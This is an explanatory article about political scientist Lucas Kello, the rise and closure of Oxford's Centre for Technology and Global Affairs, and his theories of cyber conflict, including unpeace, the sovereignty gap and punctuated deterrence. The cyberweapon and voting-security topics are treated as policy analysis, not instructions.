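# Lucas Kello and Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs

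## What was the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, and what is Kello's role now?

Lucas Kello is a political scientist at the University of Oxford who studies how new technology, especially cyberspace, changes relations between states. From 2017 he directed the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, a research centre in Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations that worked on subjects from hacking to satellites. The Centre has since closed, and its *About us* page now begins with a closure notice. The rest of the site remains online as a kind of archive.

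Kello has stayed in the department. His current departmental profile, *Lucas Kello*, lists him as Professor of Technology and Geopolitics and as director of Oxford's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research (ACE-CSR), a university-wide body whose name is easily confused with the Centre's. His main works are the books *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* (2017) and *Striking Back* (2022). Sources that call him "Centre Director", such as a December 2018 headline in the department's *Departmental news*, refer to a post that no longer exists.

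### From programme to centre

The Centre began as the Cyber Studies Programme, a smaller interdisciplinary research group that the department set up in 2014. The group soon started a series of working papers, and the European Social Fund and the Estonian Government paid for at least two of them. That may help explain why Estonia, which runs much of its public administration online, appears so often in the titles listed in *All Pages*, the index of the Centre's site.

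The larger body followed three years later. The department's news list, *Centre previous news*, dates the announcement to 9 November 2017. *Department launches new Centre for Technology and Global Affairs* links the Centre's founding idea to the disruption that cyberspace had brought to world affairs, financial markets and domestic politics, particularly the hacking during the 2016 US presidential election. Kello, then a senior lecturer, argued that the study of politics could no longer leave out technologies such as cyberspace and robotics. The department also billed the Centre as the first global research initiative on technology in a political science department at any major university. That claim depends on the restriction to political science departments, since Oxford already had an Internet Institute.

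The money came from Artur Kluz, an investor and lawyer who founded the venture capital firm Kluz Ventures. He made the founding gift, provided core funding through the firm and chaired the Centre's advisory board. The announcement does not give a sum. In a founding message, *Building Bridges between Technology and the Future of Global Affairs*, Kluz complained that too few public policies let new technologies thrive. He hoped the Centre would propose regulation that released their benefits while reducing their dangers. As an investor in new technologies, the board's chair had an obvious interest in how governments regulate them. There is no sign that this interest affected the research on cyber conflict, some of which was published before the gift.

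The Centre set out three missions in *Impact Mission*. The academic mission was to shape scholarly debate, train researchers and bring technology into political science. The policy mission was to produce knowledge about practical problems of welfare and security, and to influence major decisions. The third was to build a network of companies, governments and international institutions through workshops and partnerships.

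The network is the easiest of these to see. The page *Dr Lucas Kello* on Oxford Talks, the university's events listing, has about thirty talks under the Centre's name in a little over two years. Speakers included John Adye, a former director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), Alexander Evans, the Foreign Office's cyber director, and Joseph Cox, a journalist who spoke about the trade in undisclosed software flaws. Influence on policy is harder to establish. Kello gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, which included it in its report, and the Centre signed a partnership agreement with Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital government office. These show that officials listened, but not that anyone decided differently as a result.

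Beyond cyber conflict, the Centre worked on space governance, blockchain and digital government, and it ran a string of events on AI.

The Centre's closure notice gives neither a date nor a reason, and no public announcement has come to light. The last talk under the Centre's name took place on 15 January 2020, when Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg spoke on regulating autonomous weapons. The last dated item in the department's *CTGA publication archive* is a report of 18 April 2020 on a workshop about the space industry. Kello's later events belonged to other series, with a February 2021 talk on cyber law in a seminar series on the changing character of war and a panel the next month in a series on space. The Centre therefore seems to have stopped working in spring 2020, about two and a half years after its launch, though it may have formally closed much later.

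### ACE-CSR and outside work

ACE-CSR is primarily a status that a British government scheme gives universities, whereas the Centre was a research group with a donor and a director. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, leads the scheme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. Centres with this status have been part of the government's cyber security strategies since 2011, according to the NCSC's *Developing Our Capability in Cyber Security* (2020).

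According to *Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research*, from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, 21 universities hold this status. Assessors look for investment in research capacity, a critical mass of staff, a record of high-impact work and steady funding from several sources. Oxford gained recognition in 2012, 2017 and 2024 after an external panel of experts reviewed its case, according to Cyber Security Oxford's page on the award.

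Inside the university, ACE-CSR is an umbrella for a network of researchers in computer science, engineering, politics and other fields. The public grant record kept by UKRI, the national research funding body, is titled *Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research*. It describes the aim as providing a main point of contact for people inside and outside Oxford who want to engage with this research. Most of the work comes from the Department of Computer Science, whose Andrew Martin first headed Oxford's membership. Kello, from the politics department, now leads a network made up largely of technical researchers. Its government recognition reflects the volume and quality of their work and is not an endorsement of his own theory of cyber conflict.

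Kello is also a Strategic Advisor to the security company ISTARI. According to ISTARI's biography, *Dr. Lucas Kello*, which still gives his earlier rank of Associate Professor, he advises the company on education and "thought leadership". Kello argues that cyber threats are serious, and security companies do better when clients worry about those threats. His post is therefore relevant background, but it is not evidence against his argument.

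### Research on cyber conflict

International order means the shared purposes, rules and restraints that make dealings among states fairly predictable. A cyber operation uses computer code to steal, alter, disrupt or destroy data or the systems that depend on it. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening punishment or making success unlikely.

Most strategists learned deterrence as a Cold War idea, and the first paper of the Cyber Studies Programme criticised borrowing from the Cold War. In *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering*, Egloff (2015) argued that nuclear analogies rest on a hidden assumption that only states matter. Criminals, companies and hackers with loose ties to governments also matter online, and an analogy that leaves them out will mislead policymakers. Egloff instead compared cyberspace to the sea between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries,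 when navies shared the water with armed trading companies, pirates and privateers. Privateers were privately owned ships that attacked an enemy's vessels under a government licence, which pirates did not have.

Egloff argued that today's cyber actors resemble the maritime actors of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that states are now building military cyber forces much as they once moved from hiring privateers to maintaining professional navies. Egloff also argued that the use of private actors has harmed the states that encouraged it in both periods.

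The naval history supports the third claim well. Henry III of England issued the first privateering licences in 1243 and took half the profits. Privateers brought in large sums under Elizabeth I but were poorly controlled. According to Egloff, Walter Raleigh went on looting after England had made peace with Spain, and James I had him executed. When wars ended, privateers who found no place in the navy often turned to piracy. In 1758 Britain encouraged attacks on neutral ships carrying French colonial goods, and so many privateers joined in that Lloyd's, the maritime insurer, complained to the government.

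It is less clear how well this history can guide cooperation. States agreed to abolish privateering in 1856, and Egloff saw lessons in that for cyberspace. But by Egloff's own account, Britain pushed for abolition largely because its merchant fleet had grown so big that privateers threatened it more than they helped it. If that is why abolition happened, a similar agreement on hackers needs a leading power that loses more from proxies than it gains, and England took some six centuries to reach that point at sea. Egloff also did not want governments to revive privateering, and in a later article, *Cyber Privateering* (2016), called it a risky policy choice for the United States.

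Max Smeets, a research affiliate of the Centre, identified another difference between cyberweapons and older weapons. A missile in a silo will still work next year, but a cyberweapon may not, because it depends on a flaw in someone else's software that the owner may find and repair. In *A Matter of Time*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Smeets follows a cyberweapon through its life cycle and concludes that such weapons differ from others, in kind as well as degree, in how briefly they can do harm.

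Smeets then sets out six propositions about why some cyberweapons last longer than others. Some of the reasons are technical: the type of flaw, the means of access to the target, and the payload (the part of the code that does the damage). Others depend on the attacker and the defender. Smeets argues that short-lived weapons favour great powers, presumably because replacing an arsenal that keeps expiring takes money and staff. They also change the incentives for allies to cooperate on offence, and they call for a different pattern of funding from conventional arms programmes. Smeets suggests that their short life might also explain why states use cyberweapons so much less than they use tools for spying, though states might equally hold back from fear of retaliation.

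A cyberweapon may still work after its first use. In *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, Hall and Rowe point out that the victim must first notice the attack, work out which flaw it used, take the code apart to learn its signature, then write a repair and install it. Each step takes time, so a slow victim may stay exposed to the same weapon for a good while. This fits Smeets's view that the defender matters, and it means that nobody can put a single lifespan on cyberweapons.

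Much therefore depends on how competent particular defenders are, and the programme's sixth working paper examined one, Estonia, which has let citizens vote online nationwide since 2005. The voter casts a ballot through an application on a personal computer. One server checks the voter's identity and passes the encrypted ballot to a second, which stores it. After advance voting ends, the second server discards superseded ballots and separates each remaining vote from the voter's name. Officials then carry the votes to a computer with no network connection, which decrypts and counts them.

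In *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, Springall and colleagues (2014) had judged this design dangerous. Many proposed systems use cryptography to let anyone confirm the count without trusting the machines or the officials. Estonia's system instead relied on trust in voters' computers, the servers and the election staff, with complicated procedures meant to keep them trustworthy. Springall and colleagues concluded that attackers could change an election result without anyone noticing.

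In *An Independent Assessment of the Procedural Components of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, Nurse, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2016) asked seven people with detailed knowledge of the system how good its procedures were. Most of the seven had at least twelve years' experience of internet voting and elections. Much of what the researchers heard impressed them. Two auditors watch when officials generate the server's key or move election data, and staff check the red tape over the server's ports for tampering. During one election, a team went to a house that appeared to be spreading malicious software and found an elderly woman who had voted more than 500 times because she believed every vote would count.

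Other answers were less comforting. Officials had no formal process for learning from disputes and relied on the memory of a small, stable staff. The rules required officials to carry votes to the counting computer on DVDs, but they had sometimes used other removable devices after glitches. The organisers had to change some layers of security on the first day of voting because so many voters had unlicensed copies of Windows XP. Only about 3 per cent of voters used the phone application that lets them verify their ballot. The electoral committee thought a large-scale attack on voters' computers was highly unlikely, but Nurse and colleagues thought the committee underestimated the risk.

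The word "independent" in the paper's title needs qualifying, because the Estonian Government helped to fund the work and the researchers acknowledged that they relied on interviews and did not watch the system in operation. The seven insiders they interviewed could describe how procedures should run and admit some lapses, but they were poorly placed to report a failure that nobody had noticed, which was the danger Springall and colleagues had raised. Good procedures make tampering harder but don't prove to an outsider that the count is right. An opinion on Estonian election law in Legislationline, an online collection of legislation and legal reviews, recommends that the law define every control on internet voting and that independent bodies carry out those controls.

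## Why does Kello call cyberspace a revolution in international order?

Egloff objected that nuclear analogies leave out everyone except states. Kello criticizes the whole field of international relations. He argues that its scholars look for wars and so miss harm that falls short of war, much of which is now done through computers. He builds on this to argue that cyberspace is changing international order itself, including who counts as a player in it.

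Kello first made the case in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, a 2013 article in the journal *International Security*. He presented the full theory four years later in *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*.

### Harm below the threshold of war

In the introduction to *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, which Goldsmith (2013) quotes at length, Kello grants that cyberweapons are not openly violent, are unlikely to fit the usual definition of war between states and have not fundamentally changed the nature of war. In *The Shape of the Cyber Danger*, the Belfer Center's 2014 summary of the article, he even calls the notion of cyber "war" meaningless where the effects fall short of traditional violence between states. But he objects when scholars conclude from this that there is little for them to study. The 2007 attacks on Estonia broke nothing physical, yet by his account they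 convulsed the country's government and finances for several weeks.

The 2017 book calls this middle ground unpeace. *An Uneasy Unpeace* (Allison, 2018) quotes a definition of it as rivalry that stays below the physically destructive threshold of violence between states, but whose harm goes far beyond what states tolerate from one another in peacetime. The upper boundary is a little blurred, because one of Kello's main cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and broke hundreds of centrifuges. Kello could reply that this is far less destruction than a war causes, but then the boundary depends on an amount of destruction that the definition doesn't specify. The lower boundary also depends on an unspecified amount of harm, since states differ in what they tolerate.

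Two well-known sceptics had argued that cyber war is not a useful idea. Thomas Rid, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, measured cyberattacks against the definition of war given by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose writings still shape the field. According to CTOvision's *Cyber War and the Expanding Definition of War*, Rid found that no cyberattack had met this definition on its own and predicted that none was likely to. He argued that what people called cyber war was sabotage, espionage and subversion. Erik Gartzke, whose article *The Myth of Cyberwar* appeared in the same issue as Kello's, argued that the internet is usually a poor substitute for physical force when a state wants to coerce or conquer another.

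Kello can accept nearly all of this. He and Rid agree that hacking can do harm but doesn't conquer territory. They disagree about whether older words like "sabotage" and "espionage" are good enough to describe it. Both practices are much older than computers, and a sceptic may fairly ask what "unpeace" adds. Kello's best answer is that "unpeace" describes a lasting condition between states in which such acts never stop, rather than any single act.

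Some evidence suggests that the condition persists. France's cyber security agency knew of 1,361 security incidents in the country in 2025, up nearly two-thirds from 831 in 2022, according to figures in Le Rubicon. But the total doesn't separate hostile states from ordinary criminals, and some of the increase may come from better reporting.

### Disruption among rational states

Kello ranks technological revolutions by how much of international order they change, from first-order, the most sweeping, to third-order, the mildest. Eichensehr (2018) describes this scheme in *Today's Revolution*, a review of Kello's book. Kello believes cyberspace is causing all three kinds at once, to different degrees.

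A third-order revolution, or "systemic disruption", leaves the players and the rules in place. The states involved are rational and would rather avoid a fight, but a new technology makes their dealings harder to predict. Suppose a government finds a rival's code inside an important network. The intruder may only be copying data, or may be preparing an attack, and a government that guesses wrong may strike first. Kello's 2014 brief adds several reasons why such a crisis could go badly:

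- A victim may take so long to identify the attacker that retaliation comes too late, which weakens deterrence.
- An attack can take effect within milliseconds of its detection, while governments decide at "the speed of bureaucracy". Automated responses would be faster, but they take people out of a decision that could start a conflict.
- Nobody can reliably predict what a new cyberweapon will do. It may spread to systems its makers never meant to touch, including their own.
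- Some defenders break into an opponent's computers to stop an attack before it starts, and the opponent may take this for aggression.

Kello's argument rests on his belief that cyberspace favours the attacker. An attacker needs to understand only one way in, but a defender has to guard the whole network all the time, including against "zero-days", flaws the defender doesn't know about. Malicious code can sit undetected and adjust its attack as the defence responds. The operators of a threatened system often have no authority to act against the intruder, because that power belongs to the government or to internet providers. Computers also contain off-the-shelf or foreign parts, which may carry dormant code that an adversary can activate in a crisis.

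Jon Lindsay, then a researcher at the University of California, challenged this belief in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), his exchange with Kello. Lindsay asked why there had been so few major attacks if attackers had such an advantage. At the time, Stuxnet was the only known cyberattack to have damaged physical infrastructure, and Lindsay thought its details weakened Kello's case. The Bush administration reportedly set aside $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the cost of existing agencies and expertise. The planners spent years on preparation and reconnaissance. They also designed the code to make enrichment less efficient rather than to wreck the plant, which suggests that they worried about getting caught. Iran had left default passwords in place and known flaws unrepaired, and after Stuxnet was discovered, security researchers around the world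 provided expert analysis and repairs for free.

Kello had already argued that the cost of an attack means little unless it is compared with the cost of defence, which he called enormous. That is the right comparison, but Stuxnet illustrates it poorly, because the attack was very expensive and Iran's defence was very cheap. Iran's defence also failed, though, and a better one would have cost more. The case shows that a rich and patient attacker can beat a careless defender, but not that attackers have the advantage in general.

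On the absence of cyber catastrophes, Kello replied that fear of retaliation and of unintended damage may be holding states back, and asked in turn where all the nuclear attacks are. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons can do and no cyberattack has done the same for cyberweapons. The reply also fits poorly with the rest of his theory. If states hold back because they fear retaliation, deterrence is working better than Kello says it can. His list of the harm already done was more convincing. After the attacks on Estonia, others paralysed Georgia's central bank and communications. Stuxnet followed, and then the Shamoon virus disabled tens of thousands of machines at the world's largest oil company.

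The claim about escalation has less support. In *The Virtual Weapon* (2014), an article in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, Kello warned that a large cyberattack could set off a spiral ending in conventional strikes. Yet he wrote in his own brief that Stuxnet achieved some of what an air raid would have achieved, with less risk of a regional war.

The difficulty of identifying attackers is also open to dispute. The Duck of Minerva's *Not What We Bargained For* records that John Carlin, a US assistant attorney general, claimed the United States had "solved the attribution problem". An official has good reason to say so, since attackers who expect to be identified may be deterred. But even if Carlin was right about the United States, few other countries have comparable intelligence agencies, and Kello was as worried about the speed of identification as about its certainty.

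### States that reject the rules

A second-order revolution, or "systemic revision", happens when technology aids the rise of a state that rejects the shared purposes of international order and the accepted limits on how states pursue their aims. Kello's examples from outside cyberspace are the Soviet Union's pursuit of world revolution and the project of European union, so a revolutionary state in his sense need not be violent.

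His case in cyberspace is North Korea, whose hacking of Sony Pictures in 2014 is among the book's main examples. A poor and isolated country can't send an army to California, but it can damage a company there, partly because hacking costs less. *North Korea's Evolving Cyber Strategies* says the country can use hackers outside the state as surrogates and attack known flaws with free, widely available tools. It may also mount far more demanding operations that rely on undiscovered flaws, and its activities range from espionage to covert financial extortion.

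North Korea fits the description of a state that rejects the rules, but it began rejecting them decades before it had hackers. Cyberspace extended the country's reach, but it is hard to say that it caused North Korea's rejection of the rules or even its rise, which owes more to nuclear weapons.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, also used North Korea to test Kello's larger claim. In early 2018 the United States badly wanted to stop the country from building a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to America. Allison was sure that the government had ordered its cyber forces to do their utmost, yet North Korea's successful missile tests had become more frequent over the previous year. He offers no evidence of what those forces tried, so the example is only a rough guide. It still supports Gartzke's point well, because if the strongest cyber power couldn't stop a small country's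 missile programme, hacking is a weak way to make a determined government change course. It is weaker evidence against Kello, whose case rests on harm and disorder rather than coercion.

### New players and the sovereignty gap

The deepest change in Kello's scheme is the first-order revolution, or "systems change", in which new kinds of player challenge the supremacy of states. He has in mind hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and technology firms. He says the change concerns "not the balance of power but the balance of players". States remain the most important players in his account.

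The result is what Kello calls the sovereignty gap, the distance between a state's duty to protect its people and its power to do so. Eichensehr lists three signs of it. Private actors now threaten national security. They also provide it, to an extent earlier governments would have refused to accept. And governments can no longer count on controlling even their own disputes with each other, because private hackers may join in and push a crisis in a direction neither side wants.

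One way to close the gap would be to let companies hack back at those who attack them. Kello considered this in *Private Sector Cyber Weapons* (2019) and concluded that the benefits would be significant but the risks to the companies, innocent third parties and stability between states would be greater. His conclusion follows from the third sign, since armed companies would be more private players able to worsen a crisis.

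Lindsay doubted that cyberspace empowers the weak very much, given Stuxnet's cost and the agencies needed to build it. The two disagreed less than their tone suggests, since Kello's own brief accepts that the high cost of a high-impact operation limits what weak states and private groups can gain. His reply to Lindsay makes the smaller claim that a private group can cause an international crisis without building a Stuxnet, if it does something alarming while two governments are already at odds.

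Kello returned to the subject in a 2023 chapter, *The State in the Digital Era: Supreme or in Decline?*, which distinguishes first-order change more sharply from the other two kinds. The lesser revolutions happen within a system of states, and may even strengthen it if the new technology adds to the power of the dominant states. Only a challenge from outside the system can replace the state as its basic unit. Kello argues that such a challenge is under way in core areas of national security and has produced "state absence". This is a stronger phrase than "sovereignty gap" because it suggests that the state is missing rather than falling short.

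Recent work supports the first half of this better than the second. The Berkman Klein Center's *Who Governs Cyberspace in the Age of AI?* (2026) presents Yannis Kemel's study of policies in 29 countries, which finds that governments keep adding cyber laws while digital resilience falls, and that "private leviathans" now wield sovereign power. Weymouth likewise argues in *Digital Disintegration* (2025) that the liberal international order was a system for disciplining states and is badly equipped to deal with firms.

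But Weymouth also describes governments moving to contain the firms' power over infrastructure. EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* goes further and finds no clear sign that the state is retreating. Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the European Union's diplomatic service opened its own office in Silicon Valley in 2022. These moves could mean that firms have become diplomatic powers, or that states are learning to manage them. Governments around the world have also responded to the rise of big technology companies by asserting "digital sovereignty", which suggests that the state is not absent.

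### Estonia in 2007

Estonia is a fair test of the theory because Kello relies on it so often. In the spring of 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Attackers then launched distributed denial-of-service attacks, flooding Estonian websites with junk traffic until the sites stopped working. The disruption reached government and banks because so much of the country's public life ran online. Officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

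The case is a good example of third-order disruption. No rule established whether a flood of traffic could count as an armed attack, and nobody could quickly prove who had ordered it. Two nuclear-armed sides might have ended up in a confrontation that neither had planned.

It is a weaker example of a second-order revision. Moscow may have helped the attackers or only tolerated them, but a few weeks of blocked websites are little evidence that a state has rejected the purposes of international order.

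Kello relies most on the first-order reading of the attacks on Estonia, in which civilians brought Russia and NATO to the brink of a confrontation. But he also discusses the Russian government's complicity. He ranks private attackers by how close they are to the state, from coordinated action to "forbearance", where a government knows who they are and decides not to punish them. The closer the attackers were to Moscow, the less they look like new players challenging states, and the more they resemble Egloff's privateers, whom states used against each other. Estonia is strong evidence for a change in the players only if the attackers acted largely on their own.

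The typology also leaves out how the crisis ended. NATO did not invoke the clause, there was no armed clash, and the memorial stayed in its new place. Lindsay compared the attacks to naval blockades and economic sanctions, which have long made civilians suffer without giving the attacker much political influence. Kello's categories describe what a technology may unsettle, but they don't predict whether a crisis will pass or spread. Predicting that requires looking at the ordinary politics of the dispute, such as what each government wanted and was prepared to risk.

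More generally, Lindsay charged that Kello lets technology determine politics, and he disputed Kello's historical examples. Kello had written that British commanders in 1914 failed to see that the torpedo boat had made their large surface fleet obsolescent. Lindsay pointed out that the British fitted searchlights, small guns and thicker armour, and that the torpedo boat became obsolete instead. Kello replied that he was not a determinist and had written in the original article that a weapon's owner and purpose matter more than its nature. He said new weapons change the situation in which states make strategy but don't dictate the strategy. He defended his example of the German tanks of 1940 but did not address the torpedo boat.

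### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Kello's boldest claim is that cyberspace has changed the world more than nuclear weapons did. In his book, he writes that treating the two as equal "inflates the relative significance of the atom bomb". Allison, who was otherwise friendly to the book, thought that such hyperbole would only encourage sceptics. The book gives a long list of things that hackers "could" do, including taking down the entire American electrical grid and disabling Trident nuclear submarines, but the list of things they have done is short, whereas a nuclear war could kill everyone. The strategist Colin Gray also thought that comparing cyber power with nuclear weapons was not useful, and he found predictions of catastrophe thoroughly unconvincing.

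The Centre's account of the disagreement, *Lucas Kello's Book "The Virtual Weapon" Reviewed in The Wall Street Journal*, gives three reasons for Kello's ranking: cyberspace has changed political and social life as well as military affairs, computer systems are extremely complex, and they change very quickly.

Only the first of these reasons bears on how much the world has changed. Complexity and speed make a technology hard to understand, which is a good reason for scholars to study it but doesn't make it important. The first reason is strong, since computer networks have altered daily life far more than the bomb has, but it concerns the internet as a whole rather than cyberweapons. Allison was asking which technology is more dangerous, and Kello's reasons don't help him on that question.

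### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a harder test than any case in Kello's book, because a major cyber power went to war against a country that depends on digital services. The sceptics have been more accurate about the military value of hacking. Russia used soldiers, artillery and missiles to try to conquer territory, much as Gartzke would have expected. Gray had described cyber power as "a team player" in joint operations, which fits a war where hacking accompanies physical force rather than replacing it.

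Kello's claims about the players have held up better. In War on the Rocks, two writers with first-hand experience of the invasion warn that losing access to digital infrastructure owned by private companies is catastrophic in wartime. States now have to ask permission to use private capabilities for their own defence, which closely matches the second sign of the sovereignty gap. The writers also describe Russia exploiting unclear international law to run operations below the threshold of an armed attack, which is what Kello calls unpeace.

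This evidence is limited because it comes from people who saw how much Ukraine depended on private firms, and it doesn't measure how much damage Russian hackers did to Ukraine's army or economy. Part of it also counts against Kello. According to a report on The Republic of Agora (2023), the war showed the value of collective cyber defence, in which governments, companies and civil society work together and spread data and networks widely so that they can survive any single attack. If that kind of defence can hold against Russia, attackers have less of an advantage than Kello supposed, and private companies, which he counts among the challengers to the state, have helped Ukraine survive.

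## How does Kello think states should answer hostile cyber operations?

Kello doubts that defence alone will persuade hostile states to stop, although collective defence may have helped Ukraine withstand Russian hacking. In *Cyber legalism* (2021), he argues that Western governments have a "punishment problem". They condemn hostile cyber operations in grave language but do very little to the states responsible.

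After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama promised firm penalties, but only weak sanctions followed. When Russia hacked the Democratic Party's emails in 2016, Obama expelled some diplomats and sanctioned a narrow set of targets. In France, hackers released emails from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. Macron's foreign policy adviser spoke of a doctrine of retaliation, yet France had not even named the hackers when Kello wrote. Four years of American sanctions and indictments did not stop Russian hackers from breaking into more than a dozen US federal departments and agencies in the SolarWinds intrusion.

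Kello allows that governments might have hit back in secret, but he points out that no evidence of this had emerged and that secret punishment would do little to warn other states. He accepts that deterrence works against cyberattacks destructive enough to count as war, but thinks it fails in "unpeace", the harmful rivalry below that level.

### Cyber legalism

Kello blames cyber legalism, his term for the Western reliance on existing law and norms to prevent cyber conflict. International law focuses on violence. It lets a state defend itself by force against an armed attack, meaning one that causes serious destruction or loss of life, and it forbids a vaguer category called the use of force. No cyber operation has clearly qualified as either, although some lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force.

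Below that level, a victim can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the law excuses because another state broke it first. By Kello's account, they carry so many conditions that the law restricts the victim more than it restricted the attacker. The victim must give notice beforehand and show that the attacker broke a rule, though whether it did is often debatable. The victim can't use countermeasures against private hackers, take them jointly with allies or use them to deter future attacks.

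Kello thinks governments are sincere when they cite the law as a reason for restraint, and don't cite it only when it suits them. His best evidence is the Sony case. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, recalled that officials considered a cyber strike on North Korea but "the lawyers went nuts", because the attack could have crossed other countries' networks. Kello also cites American decisions not to attack Iraq's financial system in 2003 or Libya's communications in 2011. All three cases show restraint, but the Sony case is the only one in which he shows that lawyers caused it.

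Governments may also hold back out of self-interest. According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), states avoid harsh punishments partly because they don't want to face the same punishments for their own espionage. A government with that worry could accept Kello's whole reading of the law and still decide against a harsh response.

Kello had made much the same diagnosis in January 2018 in evidence to the House of Lords International Relations Committee's *UK Foreign Policy in Changed World Conditions*. He said that Western playbooks contained no clear instructions for punishing acts of unpeace. He ranked the United States and Britain above Russia in offensive capability, but thought Russia was ahead in doctrine, the principles for using that capability. He did not propose a remedy to the committee.

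Some of those present doubted that Russia was doing so well. Lord Grocott observed that the European Union and NATO had expanded enormously at its expense. Paul Maidment of Oxford Analytica, another witness, said that interference in the 2016 US election had failed to get sanctions on Russia lifted and had worsened relations with Washington. These points weaken Kello's picture of Russian mastery more than his case for punishment, since a state may continue operations that gain it little if they also do it little harm.

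### Punctuated deterrence

Kello's remedy is punctuated deterrence, which he first proposed in his 2017 book. Classical deterrence attaches a penalty to each offence. Kello would have the victim add up a series of offences and punish them together. A government following his advice would do roughly this:

1. It announces that it will retaliate, and that it will treat an opponent's operations as a set. Kello thinks that saying it "might" retaliate invites the opponent to assume it won't.
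2. It counts related operations as one campaign. The count includes leaks of stolen emails and other operations that damage a country's politics rather than its machines.
3. It decides for itself how much total harm calls for a penalty. Kello gives no formula and no fixed period, so the government also decides how far back to look.
4. It chooses when and where to act, and may put the whole penalty into one action or a few.
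5. It uses whatever means will hurt, inside or outside cyberspace. Kello suggests sanctions on whole sectors or economies, tougher terms in nuclear arms talks with Russia, commercial penalties on China, and stronger security guarantees for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

Kello thinks the last step matters because democracies are at a disadvantage if they answer only in kind. Their open media are easy to manipulate, while Russia and China can censor what reaches their own citizens. The West is stronger in trade and alliances.

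Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, compare Kello's idea with cumulative deterrence, which draws on Israel's long experience of conflict. In cumulative deterrence, a state uses force regularly, winning small victories until its opponents no longer want to fight. In Kello's version, the state deliberately acts at irregular times, which saves effort and leaves the opponent unsure when the penalty will come.

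Suppose, for example, that a government has privately decided to act once an opponent's operations have cost the country £300 million. In January, the opponent wipes a hospital group's computers, costing £80 million. In June, it disrupts a port, costing £120 million. In November, it steals tax records, costing £40 million, and the following March it shuts down a payments company, costing £90 million. No single operation would have led to more than a few expulsions, but the total is now £330 million. In May, the government publishes the list, bars the opponent's largest banks from its markets and disables the hackers' servers. It says that the penalty covers all four operations and that a new count has begun.

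Real cases would be harder to judge. A leaked email that embarrasses a candidate has no obvious price. The government also has to be right about who carried out every operation on the list. If someone else stole the tax records, the true total is £290 million and the opponent never crossed the threshold.

As an example of a campaign, Kello treats the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine after 2014 as parts of one Russian effort. But the victims were three different countries, and only Estonia belonged to NATO, so it isn't clear who should have counted the attacks or imposed the penalty.

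### Allies and data embassies

Kello's second book, *Striking Back*, gives allies a larger part. Evan Rosenfield, reviewing it in *The Cipher Brief*, reports that Kello wants NATO to act as a forum for a kind of "coalition of the willing" that would deliver the accumulated blows. Edward Lucas, in his review for *The Times*, describes the choice as NATO or "coalitions of the capable". A smaller coalition could act without persuading every NATO member, but it would still need a legal basis other than countermeasures, which Kello himself says allies can't take together.

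The book also recommends data embassies, which are copies of a state's essential data and systems kept abroad so that the government can continue if an attack destroys the originals. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations mentions them alongside punctuated deterrence in its summary of the book, but the two work differently. Data embassies make an attack less rewarding and don't require anyone to identify the attacker. They don't prevent theft or leaks, because keeping a copy abroad doesn't make the original data more secure.

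Rosenfield, who spent almost a decade in US intelligence, liked the book but disputed its claim that Britain and America lack Russia's hundred years of experience in information warfare. He pointed to wartime propaganda, Radio Free Europe and the CIA's covert operations. He thinks Western policymakers understand such methods well enough but don't use them. This objection is serious because Kello is offering a new doctrine, which is little help to governments that lack the will to act on it.

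### Letting companies strike back

Kello does not want companies to punish attackers. In *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, Kello defines active defence as action outside a defender's network to stop a threat, such as planting a tracking beacon in a hacker's computer. This definition excludes retaliation after the threat has passed.

He sees four benefits in letting companies do this. They could catch threats earlier, and governments could draw on experts they can't afford to hire. States could more easily deny responsibility for an operation. And a company like Sony Pictures, an American subsidiary of a Japanese parent, could respond without waiting for Washington and Tokyo to decide which of them should act.

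But foreign governments could punish the company for hacking computers on their territory. The company might also damage innocent people's machines, because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked. Kello worries most about escalation. In one of his scenarios, two governments are trying to end an exchange of cyberattacks, but companies they recruited misread or ignore the order to stop. Each government mistakes the continuing attacks for the other's policy, and the conflict grows.

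Legal permission would also help companies least in hostile countries, where they need it most, because those countries would hardly permit the hacking. Friendly countries would probably offer police help anyway.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017) was more hopeful. It compared hacking with piracy at sea, where shipowners' own protective measures helped to deter attacks after navies had proved insufficient. Kello's caution seems justified, though, because a guard on a ship can usually see the pirates, whereas a company that hacks back may be attacking a hijacked computer in a hospital. The debate has resumed in the United States, where Lawfare warns of an accountability gap if contractors conduct offensive operations. Military commanders must notify Congress about such operations, but company executives have no such duty.

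### Persistent engagement

The United States has chosen a different strategy, called persistent engagement. Its cyber forces operate continuously inside opponents' networks to disrupt attacks near their source. During the 2018 midterm elections, for example, US Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns. Kello regards this as a form of defence because it obstructs attackers without penalising them, whereas he writes that his own strategy "seeks to punish backwards".

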